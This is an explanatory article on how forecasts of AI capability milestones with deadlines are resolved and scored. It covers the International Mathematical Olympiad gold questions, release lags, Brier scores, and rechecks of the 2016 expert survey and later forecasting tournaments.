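# How often publicly available AI systems reach capability milestones by a stated deadline

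## What counts as a public AI system meeting a deadline

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence often answer a question with a deadline, such as "Will an AI system open to the public win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by a given date?" The Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students work on six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Roughly the best fifty contestants score high enough for a gold medal. Researchers, forecasting platforms and traders have been collecting answers to such questions for about a decade, and enough deadlines have passed to check how the answers turned out. Checking them depends on exactly what the question means, because a laboratory can have a system that does the task long before anyone outside can use it.

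The Olympiad question combines a capability milestone, a deadline, and an availability condition. The capability milestone is a stated, checkable thing that an AI system can do, in this case earn a gold-medal score. The availability condition specifies who must be able to use the system. The writer of a forecasting question sets all three in its resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the answer is yes or no.

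Small differences in those rules can change which systems count. Under the rules of Manifold's *Will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on IMO before 2026?*, a question on a website where people trade play money on forecasts, a system is publicly available if the public can query it directly or through a programming interface, even if its trained parameters can't be downloaded. The system may not search the internet, and it has nine hours for the six Olympiad problems. Results on past Olympiads count only if there is good reason to think the problems were not in the training data. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* had the same milestone but did not require the system to be publicly available. A reliable publication had to report a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems within a month of the contest. A well-known bet between the AI safety researchers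 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano also seems not to have required public release. A commenter on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* recalled that Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing at the end of 2025.

Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) had a stricter deadline but a looser access requirement. The system had to be accessible before the contest, but access for outside safety testers was enough. Its creator resolved it to "no" on 29 July 2025. That December, the "before 2026" question's creator wrote that a new result by the Chinese company DeepSeek, on the same six problems and under the same medal standard, very likely counted as a "yes".

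### Four dates in the life of a model

Four dates help distinguish such cases. Technical achievement is when a system, released or not, first meets the milestone. Announcement is when the developer or an outside tester makes the result known. Restricted access begins when organisations or people chosen or vetted by the developer can use the system. General availability begins when any member of the public in a served country can use it, free or for a listed price. The release lag is the time from technical achievement to the general availability of a system that meets the milestone.

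Whether a system meets a deadline can depend on which date the question counts. Suppose a developer's internal model first reaches gold standard on unseen Olympiad problems on 12 May. The developer announces the result on 20 July, lets a few vetted universities use the model from 3 September, and opens it to paying subscribers on 2 December.

| Event | Date | By 30 June? | By 31 August? | By 31 October? | By 31 December? |
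|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical achievement | 12 May | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Announcement | 20 July | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Restricted access | 3 September | no | no | yes | yes |
| General availability | 2 December | no | no | no | yes |

With a deadline of 31 August, the forecasts "AI will do this by the end of the summer" and "the public will not have it by then" were both right. The release lag in this case is 204 days, counted from 12 May. An outsider who does not know about that date will count from the announcement and get 135 days, so lags measured this way will be too short.

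The release lag varies. A developer may skip restricted access, or announce a result and release the model on the same day. If somebody finds a way to reach the milestone with a model already on sale, there is no lag. The lag ends when any generally available system meets the milestone, so if a rival releases one first, the first developer's delay doesn't affect the answer. The lag can also last months. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* recounts that an experimental OpenAI model earned a gold-medal score in July 2025, and AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that the public was still months away from using it.

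The date of technical achievement is the hardest of the four to observe. Levermore (2023) graded an old survey of machine-learning researchers, counting only results that laboratories had disclosed, and warned that this probably made the count too low. The survey defined a task as "feasible" even earlier, once one of the best-resourced laboratories could carry it out in less than a year if it chose to, which could be before any system had done it.

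A question's wording can also make it resolve differently than it would under any of the four dates. On the prediction market Polymarket, a "yes" on one contract depended on the websites of two prize projects. AI systems had reached gold-medal scores that summer, but "yes" cost about a tenth of a cent in the trades listed on Struct, a site that displays market data.

### Base rates and reference classes

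Someone forecasting a new question of this kind can start from the base rate, which is the share of comparable past cases in which the event happened. The difficult part is choosing the reference class, which is the set of past cases treated as comparable.

A hypothetical archive contains 100 dated predictions about AI, of which 40 came true, so the base rate for all AI predictions is 40%. Thirty concerned benchmark thresholds, meaning a stated score on a standard test, and 21 of those (70%) came true. Twenty concerned the release of a named product by a given day, and 10 (50%) came true. The other fifty were a mixture of predictions about robots, jobs and general intelligence, and nine (18%) came true. The opening estimate for the Olympiad question could therefore be 40%, 50% or 70%, depending on whether it is treated as an AI prediction in general, a product release or a benchmark threshold.

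None of the three classes fits it well. A gold medal is a threshold on a test, which suggests using the 70% rate for benchmark predictions, but many of those come true in a laboratory and don't require the system to be publicly available. Predictions about product releases do require availability, but a company can release the named product without reaching the milestone. A class limited to public systems reaching a contest standard by a stated day would fit, but it might contain only three cases, so one different outcome would change the base rate by 33 percentage points. Narrower classes are more relevant but give less stable base rates, and no formula determines how narrow a class should be.

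The logician John Venn raised this difficulty in 1876, when he asked for the chance that a consumptive Englishman aged fifty would live to sixty-one. The answer depends on whether one looks up Englishmen of fifty or consumptives. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Hájek argued that versions of the problem affect the main accounts of probability, including both the one that equates probability with frequency and the subjectivist one, which treats it as a degree of belief. Even a forecaster who relies on judgement instead of counting past cases has to decide which cases to learn from.

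Question selection also biases archives of AI predictions. People write questions about thresholds they find uncertain and deadlines they find interesting, so the share of "yes" outcomes partly reflects their choices. If they had set every threshold a little lower, that share would be higher with no change in the technology.

### Median forecasts

Many forecasts of AI milestones are dates, usually summarized as a median forecast. For a group, the median is the middle answer. If three people say 20%, 40% and 90%, the median is 40%, while the average is 50%. For a single forecaster, the median is the date by which they think there is a 50% chance the event will have happened.

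Metaculus, a site that pools forecasts from volunteers, asked *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024). When 21 people had forecast on the question, their combined median was 1 December 2025. The middle half of the probability ran from late June 2025 to mid-September 2026, and almost 10% fell after the start of 2030. If the median date passes with no such system, the forecast has not failed, because it gave even odds of that happening.

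The availability condition can shift the median forecast. By the time 28 people had forecast on the same question, the median date for a publicly available system had moved to 7 July 2026, while the median for Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was 15 August 2026, more than five weeks later. This difference is weak evidence at best, because far more people had forecast on the open-source question and its rules differ in other ways.

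### The Brier score and calibration

A single probability is hard to grade because a forecaster who gave 70% to something that did not happen may have been wrong or just unlucky, so graders score many forecasts together. The most common measure goes back to *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), a paper from the US Weather Bureau. Brier worried that forecasters learn to hedge or game their scores however they are graded, and he wanted a score that gave them no reason to.

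For yes-or-no questions the modern form, as *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives it in a report on an automated forecasting system, is

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where n is the number of questions, pᵢ the probability given to question i, and oᵢ the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Brier's own version added up the squared gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2, and scores from the older literature need halving before anyone compares them with recent ones.

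In the invented timeline, two forecasters give probabilities on 1 May, before any of the events, for three of them happening by 31 August. One forecaster considers each event separately. The other thinks "AI will have this by the summer" and gives all three a probability of 80%.

| Event by 31 August | Outcome | Separate forecasts | Squared gap | One forecast for all | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
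| Technical achievement | 1 | 80% | 0.04 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Restricted access | 0 | 40% | 0.16 | 80% | 0.64 |
| General availability | 0 | 30% | 0.09 | 80% | 0.64 |
| Brier score (average) | | | 0.10 | | 0.44 |

A third person who always says 50% is off by 0.5 on every question, whatever happens, and so scores 0.5 squared, or 0.25. This is the score of someone who claims to know nothing. The forecaster who used one number for everything scored worse, despite being right about the technology.

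Under this rule, where lower scores are better, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance and reports a probability q. The expected score is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is smallest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. Rounding up to 100% to sound decisive raises it to 0.30.

A Brier score of 0.25 is often too easy a standard. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another and said 30% each time would have scored 0.42 on his scale, or 0.21 on the modern one. Always stating the true base rate b scores b(1 − b). If only one milestone in ten arrives on time, saying 10% every time scores 0.09, so a forecaster who scores 0.15 on the same questions has done badly. A Brier score therefore means little without the base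 rate of the questions, and comparing scores from different sets of questions is risky.

Calibration is a narrower measure of how closely forecast probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. A grader checks this by grouping forecasts by stated probability and comparing each group with the outcomes. A well-calibrated forecaster may still not be useful. Someone who always gives a 30% chance of rain is well calibrated if it rains on three days in ten, but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella today. Brier similarly wrote that the most useful forecasts generally lie near the extremes, provided that skill justifies them.

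Judging calibration also takes many cases. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 70% to ten independent events will see five or fewer of them happen about 15% of the time. AI milestones are not independent, because one strong new model can pass the thresholds on a dozen benchmarks in the same month. Fifty resolved questions may therefore hold much less information than fifty independent ones would.

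### The no-change forecast

A forecaster's score also needs comparing with what a very simple rule would have earned. One such rule is the no-change forecast, which textbooks call the naïve method. It predicts that every future value will equal the last observed one. If the best AI score on a test is 60% today, the rule predicts 60% for next December. If no public system has won Olympiad gold, it predicts that none will have won it by then. *Some simple forecasting methods* lists this rule among the benchmarks for testing more elaborate methods.

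The no-change rule assigns zero probability to every yes-or-no milestone that nobody has yet reached. Its Brier score is then the share of those milestones that are reached, because the squared error is 1 for each "yes" and 0 for each "no". In the three-question example that is 0.33. On a set of questions where one event in ten happens it is 0.10, which many thoughtful people would fail to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* used the rule as a baseline, alongside one that extends the current trend, and noted that such rules do well when events are unlikely or quantities change slowly. AI benchmarks have seldom moved slowly, so the no-change rule should be easier to beat there. It is harder to dismiss for release decisions, because a developer that has kept a model restricted for months may well keep it restricted next month.

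### What each kind of evidence observes

Expert surveys are about the capability date. Respondents estimate when a task will become feasible for a leading laboratory, and a grader later looks for a disclosed result. Forecasting tournaments are mostly about capability too, since their organisers settle AI questions by published scores and contest results. Question platforms have questions about both capability and public release, as the several versions of the Olympiad question show. One-year forecasts and written scenarios often mix the two, with a benchmark score in one line and a product launch in the next. Public predictions by executives, analysts and sceptics are the hardest to classify, because the speaker often does not say whether "we will have" means a demonstration or something people can buy, so the grader has to choose.

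Histories of particular models supply both the date of an achievement and the date of public release. Where a developer announced a result from an unreleased system and a system of the same standard later reached the public, researchers can measure the interval between the two dates, although the date of the achievement is uncertain. Records of staged, delayed and cancelled releases show what lengthens or shortens that interval. Prediction markets on product launches cover only the release date. *AIA Forecaster* gives the example of a market on whether xAI's Grok 4 would come out before the end of 2025, which could resolve to "yes" whatever the model could do.

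## Expert surveys checked years later

In May and June 2016, a team led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of them (21%) replied. Some questions were about machines that outdo people at everything, and others were about 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a high-school history essay or beating the best human players at a particular video game. Each respondent saw four randomly chosen tasks, so between 24 and 52 people considered each one. The respondents expected AI to be able to do many of the tasks within a decade, a period that ended in mid-2026.

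### What "feasible" meant

Grace's team asked when it would be "feasible" for AI to do a task, meaning that a top laboratory could get AI to do it in less than a year. This differs from asking when AI would do the task, because the team told respondents to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to pursue it. The questionnaire is reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

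If a laboratory could have built a robot by 2021 that folds laundry as fast as a shop assistant, but did not, a forecast of 2021 would still be correct even though no such robot existed. Anyone who uses a date from this survey for a question about public systems has to allow time for a laboratory to do the work and then release the result.

The definition also makes grading difficult, because outsiders can see results but not what a laboratory could have done. Levermore dealt with this by giving the laboratories the extra year. He compared the forecasts for the first five and a half years after the survey with what laboratories had disclosed by February 2023, about a year after that period ended.

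### The scoring of February 2023

Levermore judged that AI systems had done 10 of the 32 tasks, with a 90% range of 7 to 15. The experts' answers implied about 9. His table also gives a base rate for tasks whose median dates have passed.

| Median date in the 2016 survey | Tasks | Done by February 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5.5 years | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Later than 5.5 years | 24 | 6 | 25% |

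The four milestones in the first row are grouping unfamiliar images, sorting very long lists, answering simple factual questions and winning at poker. If the forecasts were well calibrated, about half of the milestones would be met just after their median dates. Some of the eight dates had passed a year or two before the check, so the expected share is slightly above half. With only eight cases, the interval around the observed share is wide, and one different verdict would change it by 12.5 percentage points.

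*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), on the AI Impacts blog, gives the experts a Brier score of 0.19, while another version of the scoring gives 0.21. The 0.21 is the better figure to use because that version includes the full table, so anyone can recompute the score. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability in the questionnaire, so a task with a 10% chance at five years and a 50% chance at ten counted as 10%. Under that rule, one task counted as 90%, seven as 50% and the rest as 10% or less, which comes to 0.21.

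Levermore also tested whether the experts had been too hopeful or too cautious overall. Their score would have worsened to 0.26 (0.27 in the body of the same text) if they had put every date 1.5 times further away, and to 0.29 if they had put every date 1.5 times nearer. Recalculating from the table gives 0.27 and 0.25 respectively, so nearer dates would probably have worsened the score less than he reported. Both shifts still make the forecasts worse, so the experts had the general pace about right.

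It is less clear that the experts knew which tasks would come first. The no-change forecast would have scored 0.31 on these tasks, but a forecaster who knew only that 10 of the 32 would be done, and gave every task a 31% chance, would have matched the experts' 0.21. To test the ordering, Levermore shuffled the experts' dates among the tasks once and got 0.31. The average over all possible shuffles, calculated from his table, is about 0.27. The experts therefore had some sense of the order, but less than the single shuffle suggests.

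Their errors had a pattern. The six tasks done ahead of their median dates were:

- writing simple Python code
- answering open-ended factual questions
- answering questions that have no settled answer
- transcribing speech in noisy places
- explaining a game-playing program's moves
- showing a filmed scene from a new angle

Three of the four overdue tasks involved video games (StarCraft II, Angry Birds, and half of all Atari games after 20 minutes' practice), and the fourth was folding laundry. Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics. The finding of slower progress needs some caution, because a well-funded laboratory had little reason to spend a year on Angry Birds, and the task may have been feasible in the survey's sense long before anyone did it.

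### The twenty tasks that came due afterwards

By mid-2026, the median predicted dates for 28 of the 32 tasks had passed, 20 of them since Levermore's cut-off. He had already counted six of those 20 tasks as done.

Other graders count two more tasks as done. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, went through the same list in 2023 and found that the experts had predicted six tasks too early and six too late. He agreed with Levermore's ten and added the history essay, which the experts had expected in exactly that year. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, counted beating professional testers at all Atari games as done in March 2020, when DeepMind published a system called Agent57, but Levermore and Alexander did not count that task.

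The ninth task is a 5 km race through city streets in which a two-legged robot has to beat the fastest human runners. Mukherjee's *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (2026) reports that only six of the 21 robots finished the April 2025 race in Beijing, all in more than two and a half hours. A year later the winning robot steered itself and finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). The human record is 57 minutes 20 seconds. The robot averaged just under 12 minutes per 5 km, faster than any human has run that distance. That August, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026). The questionnaire specified a 5 km race rather than a half marathon, but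 a 5 km race would probably add little evidence. The experts' median forecast for this task was 2026.

| Task | Median date | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2026 | met | Levermore, Alexander |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2026 | met | same |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | met | same |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | met | same |
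| Answer questions with no settled answer | 2026 | met | same |
| Explain a program's moves in a game | 2026 | met | same |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | met, disputed | Alexander; not Levermore |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | met, disputed | Zhang and colleagues; not the other two |
| Win a 5 km race on two legs | 2026 | met | China Today, from the half marathon |
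| Handle phone banking like a human operator | 2022 | unmet in 2023 | Levermore, Alexander |
| Translate like an untrained bilingual | 2023 | unmet in 2023 | same |
| Recognise an object after one picture | 2024 | unmet in 2023 | same |
| Win at Go on a human amount of practice | 2024 | unmet in 2023 | same |
| Learn to translate speech from subtitled films | 2026 | unmet in 2023 | same |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 2026 | unmet in 2023 | same |
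| Play a random computer game after ten minutes | 2026 | unmet in 2023 | same |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2026 | unmet in 2023 | same |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 2026 | unmet in 2023 | same |
| Imitate a new song by a given artist | 2026 | unmet in 2023 | same |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 2026 | unmet in 2023 | same |

Nine of the 20 are met on this evidence. Adding the four from the first eight gives 13 of 28, or 46%. Counting the two disputed ones as not met lowers the total to 11 of 28, or 39%.

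These figures are minimums. The verdicts on the last eleven tasks and on the four that were overdue in 2023 are more than three years old, and several of these tasks, including translation and reading aloud, would very likely pass if graded again. Fifteen of the 20 tasks also had medians of exactly ten years, so laboratories have until mid-2027 to demonstrate them if they get the extra year that Levermore allowed.

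### The four tasks not yet due

The experts gave median estimates of more than ten years for four tasks: translating a newly discovered language from a single parallel text (20 years), writing a *New York Times* bestseller (30), matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition (35), and routinely proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals (50).

The Putnam is a six-hour mathematics exam for North American undergraduates, with 12 problems worth ten points each. On 6 December 2025, 4,329 students took it, and the top score was 110, according to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*. A program from the company Axiom Math, which writes proofs that a computer can check, solved eight problems by the end of the competition and the other four over the following days (Axiom Math, *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*). Eight perfect answers would earn 80 points,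 so the best student was still ahead when time ran out. But the survey task sets no time limit, so if the later solutions count, the task was met about 25 years before its median date. The result surprised even Axiom's staff, who had thought two of the problems were out of reach (Axiom, 2026).

The theorem task is harder to grade. A system has to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously" and also come up with them. Solving a famous open problem would meet only part of the requirement, because people posed the problem. Levermore and Alexander both marked this task unmet in 2023, along with the bestseller and undeciphered-language tasks.

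### Asking for a date and asking for a probability

All the median dates above come from half of the respondents. Grace's team asked that half how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. They asked the other half how likely it was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both questions are about the same belief, so the answers should agree, but they were often far apart.

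| Task | Asked for a date | Asked for the chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Handle phone banking | 90% by year 10 | 40% |
| Group unfamiliar images | 90% by year 6.5 | 50% |
| Write a high-school essay | 50% by year 7 | 25% |
| Compose a Top 40 song | 50% by year 10 | 27.5% |
| Imitate a given artist's song | 50% by year 10 | 60% |

This is the framing effect, in which people asked for a date usually give earlier forecasts than people asked for a probability. The last row shows an exception, and Levermore found others. In a sample of ten tasks, he found that the probability question gave a later forecast than the date question for five, the same forecast for three and an earlier one for two.

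The effect is large enough to change a verdict on the whole survey. Answers to the date question imply that about 18 of the 32 tasks would be feasible by mid-2026, ten years after the survey, while the ten-year probabilities add up to about 13. There is now evidence that 14 of the tasks are feasible, counting the Putnam. That is closer to the total from the probability question, but if only four of the old verdicts have changed since 2023, the date question did just as well.

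Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which of the two questions gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the results. After averaging, 20 of the 32 medians fell within ten years, compared with 28 on the date question alone. A median expert forecast can differ by most of a decade depending on the question and the method used to combine answers. For the Atari task, the date question has a median of 2026, and Grace and colleagues' combined figure is 8.8 years, or early 2025. Zhang and colleagues combined the same survey's answers by a different method and got late 2033.

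### What the later surveys add

Zhang and colleagues ran the next survey in the autumn of 2019 and collected 296 usable sets of forecasts. They asked when a task would be achieved and the achievement made public, rather than when it would be "feasible". This is much easier to check, though an announcement doesn't mean the public can use the system. The forecast dates moved earlier for 13 of the 18 tasks repeated from 2016, even though the new wording should have produced later dates by requiring a laboratory to announce the achievement as well. The forecast for the Putnam moved 29.3 years earlier and turned out to be much more accurate as a result.

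Zhang and colleagues also made an early check of the forecasts against results up to the start of 2022. The 2016 answers implied 3.92 completed tasks by then, and the researchers counted two (poker and Atari). The 2019 answers implied 1.65, and they counted one. Neither gap is statistically significant. The experts had little warning of the Atari result. Five or six months before DeepMind announced it, the 2019 respondents gave even odds of it happening by 2024.

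The main objection to trusting these survey results comes from the 2022 survey. That summer, Grace's team asked 738 respondents about the same 32 tasks. They kept every task, whether or not they thought AI had already done it, as they explain in Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents expected AI to achieve the poker task in 2027, even though a program called Pluribus had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019. They expected image grouping and simple Python code in 2025, although Alexander dates both to 2021.

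Perhaps respondents assumed that a task on the list could not already have been done, and so interpreted it as something harder. Alexander tested this with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey closed. His judges ruled that it met five of the tasks, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years, much like the rest of the list. He also found almost no correlation (0.1 to 0.2) between the order in which respondents expected tasks to be achieved and the order in which they were.

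Alexander suspects that people answer such questions with a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date for the typical task moved back three years, half of the six it would have moved if respondents had simply repeated the same number of years. A group that always says "about seven years" for a moderately hard task will look accurate if it happens to be asked seven years before the task is achieved. If he is right, the 2016 survey scored well partly because of when it was taken.

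The objection is serious, but it depends on generous grading. A respondent who knew the field could reasonably think that beating professionals in an experiment does not show that a program could win the World Series of Poker, or that ChatGPT in late 2022 did not yet answer factual questions better than an expert with internet access. The same generous verdicts also improve the score of the 2016 forecasts. A stricter grader would find the 2022 group less wrong and the 2016 group more often too early.

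The 2023 survey, with 2,778 respondents, took place after ChatGPT's release. In the roughly fourteen months since the previous survey, the expected dates had moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. Because more than a year had also passed, the average time remaining until a task was expected had shrunk by over two years, which is inconsistent with respondents always predicting the same number of years ahead. The framing effect remained. Respondents asked for a date put a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for a probability put it 34 years away.

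Compared with 2016, though, the newer dates were later for 15 of 18 tasks and earlier for only three. This fits poorly with the 2019 result, but the 2019 team used different wording and a different way of combining answers, so the surveys do not form a consistent series. Grace and colleagues see signs that their respondents are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions, and advise combining such surveys with trend extrapolation, markets and the judgement of professional forecasters.

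## Forecasting tournaments and question platforms

Researchers who answer a survey may spend only a minute or two on each task. Tournament organizers ask forecasters to spend longer on each question and to read one another's arguments, and they often offer prizes. If the mistakes in the expert surveys came from hurried answers, tournament forecasts should be more accurate.

### The 2022 tournament

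From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 172 questions about threats such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The participants were domain experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasting on many subjects. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) graded the forecasts on them.

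Four of the AI results surprised both groups. Three were scores on tests for language models: MATH (problems from school mathematics contests), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension questions on long texts). The fourth was Olympiad gold, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities that the Forecasting Research Institute reported for the outcomes that occurred.

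| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If a group neither underestimates nor overestimates progress, actual scores should land above the middle of its forecasts about as often as below. All three test scores landed well above the middle of the superforecasters' forecasts. But the four surprises are not independent, because they all reflect the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models.

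Forecasters on the Olympiad question had to predict the year in which AI would win gold, so the question could be resolved by mid-2025 only if the win came early. If no system had won, the question would still be open and missing from the results. A probability of 2.3% is still a bad miss, but a set of such questions will contain more early surprises than late ones when it is first graded.

### Losing to a rule that was worse on AI

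Over all 38 questions, the typical individual participant did no better than the no-change forecast. This seems odd, because the no-change forecast assumed no progress in AI and so must have done even worse than the participants on the AI questions.

The rule made up for this on unlikely events and slow-moving quantities, where people often expected too much change. Superforecasters thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts thought $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air that year was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

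A simplified calculation shows how the two kinds of error combine. Suppose all 38 questions had yes-or-no answers, with four AI milestones that happened and 34 other events that did not. The no-change forecast is completely wrong on the four milestones and right on the rest, so its Brier score is 4/38, or 0.105 (lower is better). A forecaster who gave the four milestones the superforecasters' probabilities and each of the other events 20% would score 0.122. That forecaster does better than the no-change forecast on the AI questions, with an average score of 0.82 against 1, but worse overall because of small errors on the other 34. Giving those 34 events 10% instead would lower the overall score to 0.095, which is better than the no-change forecast's.

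A forecaster's total score in a tournament with mixed topics is a poor guide to how accurately they will forecast AI progress. Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields had almost the same overall accuracy, with no statistically significant difference. But the experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI and less accurate on the two climate technologies. They expected more change than the superforecasters did in both cases, so their better AI forecasts may be due as much to a general expectation of progress in their own field as to knowledge of what was coming.

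The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecast. There is weak evidence that the median also beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat a rule that continued the existing trend.

The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. For one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and domain experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

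### Metaculus and the share of questions that resolve yes

Metaculus has resolved more AI questions than the tournament, mostly with shorter deadlines. In 2023 its staff reviewed 64 resolved yes-or-no questions (10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users) and 88 that asked for a value on a continuous scale (13,683 forecasts from 1,114 users). Besides capabilities, the questions covered funding, legislation, company strategy and the popularity of research fields.

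On the yes-or-no questions, the median of the users' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.207. A version that gives more weight to users with better records and pushes the result towards 0% or 100% scored 0.182. For continuous questions, the staff used the average Brier score over every possible question of the form "Will the result be below x?" The crowd scored 0.096, the weighted version scored 0.103, and a forecast that treated every value in the permitted range as equally likely scored 0.172.

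Critics had called the yes-or-no forecasts "near chance", citing a score of 0.237 on a smaller set of questions. Metaculus replied that even a perfectly calibrated crowd would score worse than 0.207 on these questions nearly a quarter of the time, because many were close calls. That is a fair defence of the crowd's calibration, but it doesn't show whether the crowd did better than someone who knew only the base rate.

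That comparison requires the share of questions that resolved yes, which the review did not give. Always forecasting the true base rate scores 0.207 when that rate is 29% or 71%, so this strategy would have beaten the ordinary crowd forecast if fewer than 29% or more than 71% of the questions resolved yes. It would have beaten the weighted forecast if the share was below 24% or above 76%.

By July 2021, Metaculus had resolved 41 questions that asked whether some AI-related development would happen by a given date, and 11 of the developments (27%) had happened. A quarter of the way through each question's life, the crowd's forecasts had averaged 43%, which implies that 17 or 18 of the 41 developments would happen. The crowd's Brier score was 0.203, slightly worse than the 0.196 that a constant forecast of 27% would have scored, though nobody could have known that rate in advance.

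If the 41 outcomes were independent and the forecasts well calibrated, a total of 11 or fewer would occur only about 2.5% of the time. But AI outcomes tend to be correlated, which makes such a low total more likely by chance and weakens the evidence that the crowd expected too much.

These questions also had very little time to resolve yes. All ran for less than a year, and half ran for 77 days or less. On some, performance did not improve, apparently because nobody had tried. On another, someone had met the technical requirement but had not submitted the result to a journal, which the rules required. A forecaster who judged AI's capabilities correctly could still lose points on questions like these.

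### Benchmarks against computing power and publications

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes and 111 questions about AI progress. Deadlines ranged from six months to more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 questions had clear answers, and the foundation published an analysis of them.

The analyst checked where each actual result fell within the crowd's forecast range. If a crowd is unbiased, results should be spread evenly, with a tenth of them in each tenth of the range. The results fitted that pattern across all 69 questions, but opposite errors appeared when the analyst separated the questions by subject.

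| Subject | Example of a question | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | best score on a language or image test | forecasts too low |
| Computing power | performance per dollar of the best chip | forecasts too high |
| Publications | number of papers in a field by a date | forecasts too high |
| Economics | market value of technology companies | slightly too high, perhaps by chance |

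The gap between benchmarks and each of the other subjects was statistically significant, though less clearly for economics. Different people made the same error on benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, which had later deadlines.

The analyst was rightly wary of the reading that AI improves quickly on well-defined tests while its effects outside the laboratory lag behind. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and do little AI training. Over six months, the number of new papers may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Forecasts that were too high on these subjects are very weak evidence about whether AI products arrive late.

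The crowd was also less accurate than usual. Its average logarithmic score, which is higher when a forecaster places more probability close to the actual result, was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all continuous questions on the site. A forecast that treats every value as equally likely scores zero, and about 70% of the crowd's forecasts did better than that. Even a forecaster who knows the exact odds can't beat such a forecast every time. For the total of two dice, they would beat it on only two throws in three, because totals such as 2 and 12 sometimes come up.

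The misses were mostly large. When the crowd expected too much, the actual result was more likely to fall in the bottom tenth of its forecast range than between there and the middle. Accuracy did not depend on the time between the close of forecasting and a question's resolution, or on the number of forecasters, although every question had at least 25. In an earlier, smaller series from 2019 and 2020, a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts scored 1.77 on the continuous questions and showed no sign of bias in either direction.

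Most of the tournament's deadlines fell before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Forecasters have since had several years to notice that they were underestimating benchmark scores, and a newer panel's forecasts can show whether they have adjusted.

### The expert panel begun in 2025

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced monthly surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute started that summer. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, people who work in the industry and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

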